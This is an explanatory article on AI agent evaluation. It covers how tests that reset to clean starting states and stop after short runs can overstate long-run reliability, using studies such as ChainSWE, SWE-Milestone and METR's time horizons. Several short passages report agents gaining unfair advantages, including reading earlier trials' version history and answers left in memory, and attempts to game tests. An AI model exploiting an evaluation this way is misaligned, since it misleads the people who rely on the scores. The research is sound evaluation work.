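# Can short AI agent tests from favourable starting states show long-run reliability?

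## How agent tests set the starting state and the length of a run

An AI agent is an AI model together with the prompt, tools, memory and software that let it act over many steps. Companies use agents to repair software, operate desktop programs and answer customers. Before relying on an agent, they usually test it by giving it a task and checking the result. The test normally starts from a state that an engineer has prepared and ends within minutes or hours, but a deployed agent may work for weeks in files and accounts that its earlier actions have changed. How well success in a test predicts success in deployment depends on details of the test that a single score does not include.

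### One bug in a clean repository

In one kind of coding test, an evaluator copies a software repository as it stood just before its maintainers fixed a bug, then gives an agent the bug report and a command line. The agent might open a file, search for a function, edit a line, run the tests, read the error and edit again. Each action, together with the output it returns, is a step. The environment is everything the agent can act on, including the repository and the operating system. A run, also called a trial, episode or rollout, is the whole attempt, from the first step until the agent stops or is stopped. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug reports from popular Python projects, uses this setup. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a repair passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. The agent's closing message does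 not affect the result, even if it claims success.

The starting state is everything in place when the run begins, not just the files. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists what an evaluator has to declare when starting an agent from a checkpoint, which is a saved or constructed state: the environment, the history the agent can see, the information it receives and its budget. In a bug-fixing test, these are the repository at one commit, an empty conversation, a report that may or may not name the faulty module, and a limit on steps, tokens or minutes. Two evaluators using the same repository and bug run different tests if only one names the module. Hardware also affects results. In internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

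A run ends when the agent reports completion, meets a success condition or hits a limit on time or actions. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, point out that such a limit can be part of the task or only the point where the evaluator stops watching. If the claim being tested is "repairs the bug within 30 actions", an agent that needs 31 has failed. If the evaluator stops watching after 30 actions to save money, the same run shows only that the agent had not finished yet.

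### Why evaluators reset the environment and keep runs short

Between runs, the evaluator resets the environment to its start state, mainly to make the test repeatable. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for benchmark builders, which includes clearing all leftover data before each task and freezing the environment on release. It cites KernelBench, whose builders left the correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history from previous trials. Leftovers can also lower scores, for instance when one run exhausts a resource that the next one needs.

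Casheekar and Tangirala isolated this carry-over in an experiment that used no model. They replayed fixed tool calls in pairs of runs, where the first run requested a write to a service and the write landed after a set delay. When both runs shared the service, the late write changed the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs, which was every pair with a delay above zero. With separate storage, or with a reset that the experimenters verified, it changed none. They chose the delays themselves, so the count doesn't measure how often real benchmarks have this problem, but it does show that runs with different numbers aren't necessarily separate trials. They also reviewed ten public test protocols. Eight stated explicitly how they reset or deliberately kept state, but only three gave explicit evidence for counting runs separately. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark whose tools include calendars,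 notes and email, uses a practical check in which a checking agent rebuilds each environment twice from nothing and compares the two copies.

The cost of long runs keeps tests short. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 software tasks that take agents several hours each, reports an average of 27.2 million tokens per run (a token is a word or piece of a word) and a longest run of 877.4 million. A single run can cost hundreds of dollars, and a full sweep with five repetitions costs tens of thousands. According to the paper, one or two repetitions are too few to distinguish configurations that differ slightly. *Transect* (2026) makes the more general point that, within a fixed computing budget, using more compute per evaluation may leave room for fewer repetitions. For example, a thousand hours of agent time is enough for 6,000 ten-minute runs or 125 eight-hour runs. If the true success rate is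 90% and the runs are independent, the short runs estimate it to within 1 percentage point (at 95% confidence) and the long ones only to within about 5.

Writing and running long tasks takes a lot of resources, so *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) automates part of the task construction. It also lets each trial run for three hours and scores the work every 30 minutes, so an evaluator can follow progress within one run instead of comparing unrelated short and long runs.

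Short runs also make failures easier to locate. If the agent had one bug to fix and the tests still fail, an engineer knows which task went wrong and can quickly read the whole record. After six hours and several hundred edits, the final score doesn't show the abandoned strategies, the recoveries or any attempts to game the test, and according to *Transect*, the record can run to hundreds or thousands of pages. Peng and colleagues therefore distinguish deployment benchmarks, which measure whether the complete system succeeds under realistic budgets and rules, from diagnostic benchmarks, which use controlled comparisons to find out why it behaves as it does. They hold that neither replaces the other. The clean repository with one bug suits diagnosis, but its score is misleading as a forecast for deployment.

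### Capability and reliability

Capability is success on a single attempt. Reliability is the probability that an agent keeps succeeding over a stated horizon, under stated conditions. An agent that repairs a given bug in 90% of attempts has high capability on that bug. The chance that it succeeds eight times in a row, if the attempts are independent, is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

So a user who needs eight successes out of eight will get them less than half the time. The agent would need to succeed on 98.7% of single attempts to have a 90% chance of eight in a row.

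Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a pass@8 of 99.999999% and a pass^8 of 43%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several candidate repairs and keep whichever works. Because every caller expects the right answer, pass^k is the better measure for a customer service desk.

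The formula pass^k = pᵏ holds only if the attempts are independent and share the same success probability p. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested this condition in *Beyond pass@1* and found it systematically violated. They quote a result from the retail tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer service test, in which OpenAI's older model GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts on 25% of tasks. The formula would predict 2%. Differences between tasks can account for a gap in that direction, because an agent that nearly always solves the easy tasks and nearly always fails the hard ones will pass all eight attempts far more often than the formula predicts from its average. For example, two agents could both average 90% over a hundred tasks, one by always solving the same ninety and the other by having a 90% chance on every task. The first would have a pass^8 of 90%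 and the second 43%. Because their averages are the same, distinguishing them requires repeated runs of each task.

All eight attempts in pass^8 start from the same reset state. An agent at work instead starts each new job in the state the last one left behind, and small chances of failure compound over the steps of each job. Pass^k measures how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats a task, which is only part of reliability over a long stretch of work.

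### Reliability against accuracy in 15 models

The fullest attempt so far to measure agent reliability separately from accuracy comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. The group at Princeton thinks this definition cannot yet transfer directly to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which demands an agent will meet or which operating conditions a guarantee should cover. They split reliability into four dimensions and measure those with twelve metrics:

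- Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, by similar actions and at similar cost.
- Robustness is how much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual success.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks constraints, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how much harm follows.

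Their overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately because an average would hide catastrophic behaviour that occurs 1% of the time in an agent that behaves well the other 99%.

One study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that includes web research, and on 26 τ-bench tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. It ran each task five times under ordinary conditions, and also with reworded instructions, altered formats and injected faults. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models coped well with failing tools, but several lost accuracy when requests were reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they would fail.

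Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 when the agent always succeeds and also when it always fails. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0 on this metric, even though it has become more useful. The group separates consistency from accuracy because an agent that fails on a fixed, known set of tasks is easier to debug and contain than one that fails at random. That is a fair reason to measure it, but a high score does not mean that the agent will keep succeeding. The study also used only one software setup per benchmark, and its repeated runs restart the same tasks instead of continuing for longer. The group notes that existing benchmarks evaluate episodes lasting minutes, and it lists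 sessions of several hours or days among the open problems. Its results are good evidence that accuracy is a poor proxy for consistency even when every run starts fresh, but they do not show what happens as a run gets longer.

### What "long horizon" can mean

"Longer" needs a unit. Peng and colleagues find five quantities behind the phrase "long horizon":

- the minimum number of effective actions that the task requires;
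- the number of milestones that an evaluator can check separately;
- the depth of the dependency chain, meaning how many stages must each build on an earlier one;
- the duration of the run;
- the amount of earlier history visible to the model.

A task's difficulty, the number of stages in it, the dependence between those stages, the length of the run and the number of files changed often increase together, but they don't have to. Renaming a hundred unrelated variables takes a hundred stages that barely depend on one another. Moving an application to a new database design may take only four stages (the design, the storage code, the interface and the programs that use it), but each depends on the one before. An agent can take many steps to fix an easy bug if it keeps retrying, and it can change hundreds of files in one step with a single command.

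The length of a run can be measured in different ways. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) counts cumulative tokens instead of hours, because clock time depends on both the model's speed and the evaluator's, and several agents working in parallel use more tokens in an hour than one does. Khanal and colleagues sort tasks by the time a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and record the expected number of tool calls separately because the two diverged in a pilot study. A long task also does not necessarily require a long context, the amount of text a model can attend to at once. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note in *The Horizon Gap* that an agent can work through a long task with a short context by summarising as it goes.

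### Three ways a short test can mislead

A favourable starting state is cleaner, or further along, than the one the agent would usually have produced itself. A short run from such a state can give the wrong impression in three ways.

The evaluator may start the agent in a state it would never have reached by itself. Suppose a security team tests whether an agent would copy a customer database by starting it logged in as an administrator, and the agent copies the database in nine runs out of ten. If it had started outside the network, it might never have obtained the login. The state's reach rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent gets there by its own actions, would then be close to zero, and the 90% would apply only to runs where the agent is given the login.

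Starting each task from a clean state also removes any problems the agent caused in earlier tasks. When a coding agent fixes five bugs in one repository, it works on the fifth in code it has already edited four times. Its third fix might have changed how the program stores dates, and that change could interfere with fixing a fifth bug in the calendar. An evaluator who supplies a fresh copy of the repository for each bug won't see this interference.

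A run may also stop too soon to include a rare but important situation. For example, an agent might look after a company's server, deleting old files and restarting failed jobs. About twice a year the backup disk fills up, and the usual clean-up command would then erase the only good copy of the accounts. A week-long test has roughly a 4% chance of including such a day. If it doesn't, the agent can pass without a single error, and the test won't show what it does when the disk is full.

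## How the starting state changes the measured success rate

An agent's measured success rate is an average over the states from which its runs start. Let V(s) be the probability that the agent succeeds within a fixed horizon when it starts from state s, and let μ(s) be the share of test runs that start there. Apart from sampling error, the test measures

J(μ) = Σ μ(s) V(s), summed over all starting states s.

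V(s) depends on the agent and the task. The evaluator chooses μ, often without realising it, by resetting every run to the same commit or desktop. In deployment, users, other programs and the agent's own earlier work determine the agent's starting state.

Suppose a coding agent succeeds 90% of the time from a clean repository and 40% of the time from a messy one, which might contain half-finished edits or a test that an earlier job broke. A test with only clean starts gives 90%. If half the repositories in real use are messy, the success rate is

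0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

Both 90% and 65% are correct averages for the same agent. Running the clean test 10,000 times would only measure the 90% more precisely.

The mix of starting states can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose agent A succeeds 95% of the time from clean states and 30% from messy ones, while agent B succeeds 85% and 60% of the time. A scores 10 points higher when every start is clean. The two are level when a quarter of starts are messy, and B scores 10 points higher (72.5% against 62.5%) when half are. A company that relied on an all-clean test would therefore choose the worse agent if more than a quarter of its tasks started from messy states.

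An agent's own work also affects how often it meets a messy state. If the agent with success rates of 90% from clean states and 40% from messy ones leaves the repository clean after each success and messy after each failure, its success rate is 90% on the first job, 85% on the second and 82.5% on the third, and levels off at 80%. If instead one failure leaves the repository messy for good, the rate falls to 59% by the tenth job and keeps falling towards 40%. The all-clean test gives 90% in both cases. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to examine the state the agent leaves behind, which a reset erases.

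### The mismatch between starting states and visited states

The problem is older than language-model agents. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) studied programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They defined performance as an average over a distribution of starting states, as above, but they averaged discounted reward (later rewards count for less) instead of success within a fixed horizon. They were concerned that a program can seem close to optimal in the states it visits while performing badly in states that a better program would visit.

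They illustrate this with a row of states that has a goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions move left and one moves right. With about 50 states, a learner that acts at random needs around 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal from the left-hand end. Until it gets there, its experience gives it no reason to prefer moving right.

Their remedy is a restart distribution, which drops the learner into states that the experimenter has chosen. Let μ(s) be the share of restarts in state s, and d*(s) the share of (discounted) time that an optimal program would spend there. Suppose that, over the states the learner visits from these restarts, better choices of action could improve it by less than ε on average. Kakade and Langford prove that its shortfall from optimal performance is at most

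ε/(1 − γ)² × the largest value of d*(s)/μ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. The ratio d*(s)/μ(s) measures the mismatch. If an optimal program spends 20% of its time in a state that gets 1% of the restarts, the ratio is 20 and the guarantee is twenty times weaker than with a perfect match. If a state that matters gets no restarts, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

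Their theorem is about learning, but a similar limit for testing follows from the definition of the average. An agent's failure rate in deployment is at most its failure rate in the test multiplied by the largest ratio of a state's share of deployment to its share of the test. The agent that fails 10% of the time from clean states and 60% from messy ones would fail 22.5% of the time in a test where a quarter of the starts are messy. If half the states in deployment are messy, the largest ratio is 2, so the failure rate there cannot exceed 45% (it is 35%). In an all-clean test, the ratio for messy states is infinite, so even a perfect result puts no upper limit on the failure rate from those states.

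In training, by contrast, favourable starts can help. In *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022) trained one simulated robot to tidy a tabletop from the standard starting position and another from states that an optimal program passes through, some of them close to the goal. The robot trained from the optimal program's states learned faster and ended up performing nearly 18% better. They evaluated both robots from the standard position, so the gain was real. If they had also started the evaluation closer to the goal, they could not have separated better learning from an easier test.

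### Why an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the horizon

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learn by copying an expert's demonstrations. Each action such a program takes affects what it sees next, but developers usually treat the task as an ordinary prediction problem, in which the program faces the same kind of inputs it saw in training.

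Suppose that the program makes a mistake with probability ε per step in states that the expert visits. A mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, and its training gives no assurance about how it behaves there. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t of a T-step run then costs T − t + 1 mistakes in total, so the expected number is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

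which grows with the square of the horizon. The usual statement of the bound is T²ε. With ε at 0.1%, the sum comes to about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 20 in 200 steps. If the error rate stayed at 0.1% in every state, the program would average 0.1 and 0.2 mistakes.

Quadratic growth is a worst case, and many agents will do much better. A coding agent that sees a test fail and undoes its edit is back in a familiar state, so it loses a few steps instead of the rest of the run. Ross and Bagnell also proposed training over several episodes, in which the learner's own behaviour influences the states where the expert gives demonstrations. This can reduce the growth to linear, or nearly so. Today's language-model agents don't learn only by imitation, so there is no reason to expect quadratic growth from them in particular. The argument still applies to them in one way, because an error rate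 measured in states that someone else prepared may not hold in states that the agent has made for itself.

### Fixing bugs in a repository the agent has already edited

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *CHAINSWE*, measured this difference for coding agents. They took 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects and arranged them in 100 chains, 97 of which have three bugs. The fixes in a chain overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. Each agent worked through every chain in three modes:

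- With a corrected start, the evaluators restored the original repository before each bug and applied the maintainers' own fixes and tests for all the earlier bugs in the chain.
- With a self-made start, the agent worked in one repository that kept its previous edits, but began a new conversation for each bug.
- With a self-made start and memory, the agent also kept the conversation from the earlier bugs.

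Every mode had the same limits of 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug. This makes the comparison between the first two modes unusually clean, since the agent receives different files but has the same amount of time to work on them.

Jin and colleagues tested seven models, each with three ways of managing a long conversation. Averaged over these 21 combinations, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from corrected repositories and 36.5% when they started from repositories they had made themselves. Every combination did worse when it started from its own repository. The smallest relative drop was 29%, for GPT-5.5 with its full conversation history (from 69.1% to 49.0%). The largest was 48%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with separate sub-agents to view and edit files (from 48.4% to 25.0%).

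The results for each position in the chain show where the loss comes from. These are the percentages of bugs fixed in the 97 three-bug chains, averaged over the three ways of managing the conversation:

| Model | Corrected start: bug 1 | bug 2 | bug 3 | Self-made start: bug 1 | bug 2 | bug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.2 | 58.1 | 56.4 | 51.9 | 33.7 | 20.6 |
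| GPT-5.4-nano | 50.2 | 61.9 | 59.1 | 50.5 | 32.0 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 39.0 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.3 | 48.8 | 53.3 | 44.7 | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 59.8 | 36.1 | 19.6 |

The first bug works as a control because the agent hasn't edited anything yet. Both modes start from the same files, and their scores agree to within about a percentage point. By the third bug, the average success rate across models is 65% from corrected repositories and 22% from those containing the agent's own earlier edits. The later bugs are not harder in themselves, since success from corrected repositories goes up along the chain.

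Jin and colleagues also counted 663 failures on second and third bugs in self-made repositories among agents that kept their full conversation history. In 318 of these (48%), the same system fixed the same bug when it started from the corrected repository. The share was 43% for second bugs and 52% for third bugs.

Some of those 318 failures are probably due to chance. An agent that fixes a particular bug in 60% of attempts will sometimes succeed in one mode and fail in the other, even if the starting files are identical. Counting the same kind of flip on first bugs would help estimate how many to expect from chance. Chance affects the averages in the table less, because chance flips go in both directions and largely cancel out.

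### How an earlier fix spoils a later one

Jin and colleagues describe two ways this happens. One is overshoot, where the agent edits more than the fix requires. In one chain from amaranth, a toolkit for hardware design, the maintainers' fix changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. A later bug involved two of those three files, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

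In an undershoot, the agent edits too little. The maintainers of MONAI, a medical imaging library, fixed one bug by changing five files. The agent changed only the two files named in the bug report and left out three supporting changes. On a later bug, it edited the right file correctly, but a test still failed because it relied on code the agent had never written.

Where Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to a single shared file, undershoots outnumbered overshoots by roughly nine to one. Most of these repositories contain little obvious damage but lack something that a later fix needs, so "messy" is a slightly misleading word for them. A test of the current bug alone may not detect the gap. In 40% of the 318 failures, the later edit broke code that had worked before. In 34% the agent produced no usable patch, and in 25% it left the bug unfixed without breaking anything else.

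Keeping the conversation history made little difference to average success, which was 36.9% with it and 36.5% without it, though GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. An agent that remembers its earlier edits still has to work in a repository with missing code. Summarising the conversation or delegating edits to sub-agents was associated with larger losses (40% and 41%) than keeping the full history (33%). To predict performance over a sequence of jobs, an evaluator therefore needs to test the same model with the same memory system that will be used in deployment.

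### Why success on whole chains barely fell

The study counts a chain as solved only if the agent fixes every bug in it. The average share of chains solved fell only from 20.0% with corrected starts to 17.0% with self-made ones. This seems to conflict with the study's other results, since per-bug success fell by 22 points.

The explanation is that, in self-made repositories, agents fixed the third bug mostly in chains where they had already fixed the first two. They fixed the third bug in about 22% of chains and every bug in 17%, so they fixed the third bug after an earlier failure in at most about 5% of chains. With corrected starts, they fixed 65% of third bugs, most of them in chains where they had failed at least once.

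An agent's own edits did relatively little harm when its earlier fixes had passed their tests. The heavy losses came after a failed fix, which the evaluators committed to the repository and left there. This is realistic for an agent that works without supervision. A team that runs the tests and rejects failed patches would have fewer bad edits in its repository, but each rejection would leave a bug unfixed, and later work may depend on that fix. The agent's success rate for such a team could be between 36.5% and 58.9%.

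How Jin and colleagues selected the chains also affects the size of the gap. They first ran another model, Qwen3.7-Max, from corrected starts and kept only the chains in which it fixed more than half the bugs. They wanted to measure how well agents carry work forward, and bugs that no agent can fix can't help measure that. But agents would fail on those bugs in both modes, so leaving them out makes the average difference larger. Requiring the fixes to overlap has a similar effect, because bugs in unrelated parts of a program are less likely to interfere with each other. The 22-point gap therefore applies to connected bugs that agents can usually fix one at a time. The gap might be smaller for a typical maintenance queue, which includes unrelated and very hard bugs.

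### New features and regressions in longer projects

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with larger pieces of work. Its 98 milestones come from seven open-source projects in five programming languages. Each milestone is a group of code changes that together achieve one development goal, and the average milestone involves 27 files. In the continuous setting, the agent receives each milestone after completing the ones it depends on, and all its edits stay in the repository. In the isolated setting, the agent starts each milestone from a snapshot of the code that the project's own developers had written up to that point.

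Their score combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the tests for the new features that the agent gets to pass. Precision is the share of changed test results that are improvements:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1).

The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. An average milestone has 17 tests for new features and more than 6,200 for existing ones. An agent that passed 15 of the 17 new tests but broke 30 of the old ones, or half a percent, would have a recall of 88%, a precision of 35% and a score of 50%.

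Leading models scored over 80% in the isolated setting, but in the continuous setting the best of 15 combinations of model and agent software scored 38.03% (Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework). No combination fully completed more than 13.37% of milestones. The biggest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. All these models date from early 2026 or before, so the scores don't show what newer agents can do.

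As the projects went on, recall kept growing almost linearly, while precision levelled off for every model. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents can still write new features but can't stop old ones from breaking. The evidence supports the claim about breakage well, but the claim about new features needs qualifying. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but that rate was lower than it had been from canonical snapshots. The mean score of 80% from snapshots requires a mean recall of at least 67%, even with perfect precision, whereas the highest recall in continuous work was 56%.

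Deng and colleagues followed each test that went from passing to failing until the agent repaired it or the run ended. At later milestones, a growing share of Claude Opus 4.6's failures came from earlier milestones. These included tests that could no longer run at all. One early mistake may therefore count against an agent many times. Counting it each time is a fair way to measure the condition of the software, but it doesn't mean that the agent makes new mistakes at a faster rate.

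The two studies differ on the most common kind of original mistake. Jin and colleagues mostly found edits that left something out, while Deng and colleagues attribute about 57% of the events in their failure chains to edits made in the right place but with faulty logic. Much of the difference could come from how the studies categorised mistakes. Jin and colleagues compared how much the agent and the maintainers edited, which leaves no separate category for a complete but incorrect fix. Deng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 assign the causes, so their figure also depends on that model's judgement.

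Their gap is harder to attribute to the starting files than the one in ChainSWE. In continuous work, the agent's files, its visible history and the length of its session all change together. The difference between 80% and 38% is useful to someone who is choosing between resetting an agent for each task and letting it run on. It can't tell an engineer how much would be gained by cleaning up the repository alone. Working that out requires a comparison in which only one part of the starting state changes. (How to combine scores from separate stages into a prediction for a full run is a further problem.)

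### What a corrected repository gives away

Both studies compare the agent's own repository with one that contains the developers' code. The developers' version doesn't have the agent's mistakes, but it also shows the agent how the maintainers structured the earlier features, what they named their functions and where they put shared code. In ChainSWE, it also includes the maintainers' tests for the earlier bugs. An agent fixing the third bug from the developers' version can study two accepted solutions to related problems in the same code.

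Average success along corrected chains rose from 55% on the first bug to 65% on the third, which fits this explanation, though the later bugs might just have been easier. If the extra code does help, part of the gap between corrected and self-made starts comes from seeing the maintainers' solutions rather than from the agent's errors.

Hidden tests can add to this advantage. An agent might implement a feature correctly but use a different internal name from the maintainers, and then fail a later test written for their version. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests in their source datasets check details that the bug reports don't mention, so an agent could not have known what a later test would require. The projects in both studies are also public, so a model may have seen their code in training. Any code it memorised will match a canonical snapshot better than a repository that the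 agent has changed in its own way.

An evaluator could separate these effects by also starting agents from a repository in which a different programmer had fixed the earlier bugs correctly, but without following the maintainers' design. If agents did as well there as from the maintainers' code, their lower success rate in their own repositories would be mostly due to their own failed or incomplete fixes. If they did much worse, the original comparison would have overstated the damage from those fixes. Such repositories would take a lot of work to produce by hand, though some could come from chains that other agents had solved.

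### When an agent benefits from its own earlier work

An agent's previous work can also make the next job easier. In ChainSWE, two of the 21 combinations solved more whole chains from self-made starts than from corrected ones. With summarised conversations, GPT-5.5 solved 25 chains instead of 23, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20 instead of 19. Jin and colleagues suggest that a correct earlier fix leaves behind helpful context. That is plausible, but a difference of one or two chains in a hundred could easily be chance, and both combinations still fixed far fewer individual bugs from self-made starts. Of the other 19, 17 solved fewer whole chains and two solved the same number.

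There is better evidence that continuous work reduced the effort agents needed early on. In the SWE-Milestone runs, agents working continuously generally took fewer turns than isolated agents between about 10% and 50% of the way through a project, with a median of about 0.83 turns for each turn an isolated agent took. They already knew the code and didn't have to explore it again. This advantage disappeared later, as accumulated errors needed more and more debugging. An evaluator who tested only the first half of these projects could reasonably conclude that continuous work was more efficient.

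*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested what happens when an agent loses its earlier work. It contains 68 data analysis tasks, averaging 33 requests each, based on notebooks from Kaggle, a data science competition site. The agent works in a programming session that keeps its variables and intermediate tables. A later request might ask it to change a definition or return to a result from ten requests earlier. Across five models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of the tasks, though the requests also became more dependent on each other.

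For the reset experiment, Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on each task twice. In one run, the programming session continued throughout. In the other, they cleared the session once but left the conversation intact, so the agent had to rebuild whatever it needed from the conversation. They then compared accuracy on the requests after the reset with accuracy on the same requests in the uninterrupted run. The reset raised accuracy slightly where the uninterrupted run had scored below 70%, but lowered it substantially where that run had scored above 70%.

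Xu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. A reset removes wrong intermediate results before they can affect more answers, but it also removes correct ones the agent would have reused. The mechanism makes sense, and they found that errors inherited from earlier requests were the largest category of long-run failure. However, they grouped the tasks by their score in the uninterrupted run, then measured the gain from the reset against that same score. If scores vary from run to run, tasks that happened to go badly the first time will tend to improve on a second attempt, and tasks that went unusually well will tend to get worse, even without a reset. Part of the pattern may be regression to the mean. They also used the uninterrupted score to choose when to reset each task, and left out five tasks on which the uninterrupted run got at most one answer right.

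A third run of each task would help settle the question. The evaluator would run each task twice without a reset and once with one, group the tasks by their first no-reset score, and compare the second no-reset score with the reset score within each group. Any remaining difference would be due to the reset.

The two kinds of reset also leave an agent in very different positions. In ChainSWE, the evaluators replaced the agent's work with correct work by other people, while Xu and colleagues cleared the session and put nothing in its place. Both starting states are clean, but only the corrected repository is reliably favourable. An empty session sets back an agent that has worked well so far, so a test that starts there could underestimate how well the agent would have continued. An evaluator who plans to reset an agent between jobs should test it from the state that the reset will produce.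 An evaluator who plans to let the agent continue needs starting states from its own earlier runs, including those that went wrong, and may want to add deliberately damaged states if those runs contain too few.

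## Extrapolating from short runs to long ones

An evaluator who can run a thousand ten-minute tests may still need to know how an agent will perform over eight hours. The usual shortcut is to measure the success rate on short runs and use it to calculate the rate for longer ones. This works well for some tasks, but it depends on an assumption about when agents fail, which researchers can now check against tens of thousands of recorded runs.

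### Success over n steps

Suppose that a task takes n steps and the agent has to get every one of them right. Its chance of success is the chance of getting step 1 right, times the chance of getting step 2 right given that step 1 was right, and so on up to step n. That is true of any agent. If all n of these chances have the same value p, the product is

P(success) = pⁿ.

The constant failure rate assumption is that every step has the same independent chance of failure. Under this assumption, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 10 steps in a row 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time.

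Setting pⁿ equal to a threshold q and solving for n gives the horizon at which success falls to that threshold:

n = ln q / ln p.

Rounded down to whole steps, the horizons are:

| Success per step | 90% success | 80% success | 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 22 | 68 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 223 | 692 |
| 99.99% | 1,053 | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer. An improvement that is barely visible in a one-step test can therefore make a large difference over a long run.

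There is a good case for extrapolating this way. Many long jobs consist of pieces much like the short ones. An agent that moves 200 files to a new version of a library, for example, does roughly the same thing 200 times. The formula has only one unknown, which short runs can estimate cheaply and precisely. It also describes many agents fairly well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline across 10,664 runs, and pⁿ fitted better than a straight line or a threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then dropping sharply. The comparison fitted the curves to long runs as well as short ones, so it supports the formula's shape more than its use in predicting long runs from short ones. An evaluator with only short runs could not have told which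 eight combinations would drop sharply.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to tasks that don't divide neatly into steps. He measured a task's length by the time a person would need for it, and assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

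S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Only the total time enters the formula, so it makes no difference whether someone describes a job as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute ones.

The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the half-life, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He offered the model as a rough description and a baseline for spotting deviations, and said it still needed a formal statistical test.

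### METR's time horizon

Ord's data came from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR times skilled people on software, security and research tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and gives the same tasks to agents. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It is not how long the agent runs, and an agent with a five-hour horizon will still fail some five-minute tasks.

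*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) used a larger set of tasks. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) then made a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks.

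### Testing the half-life model on the 80% horizon

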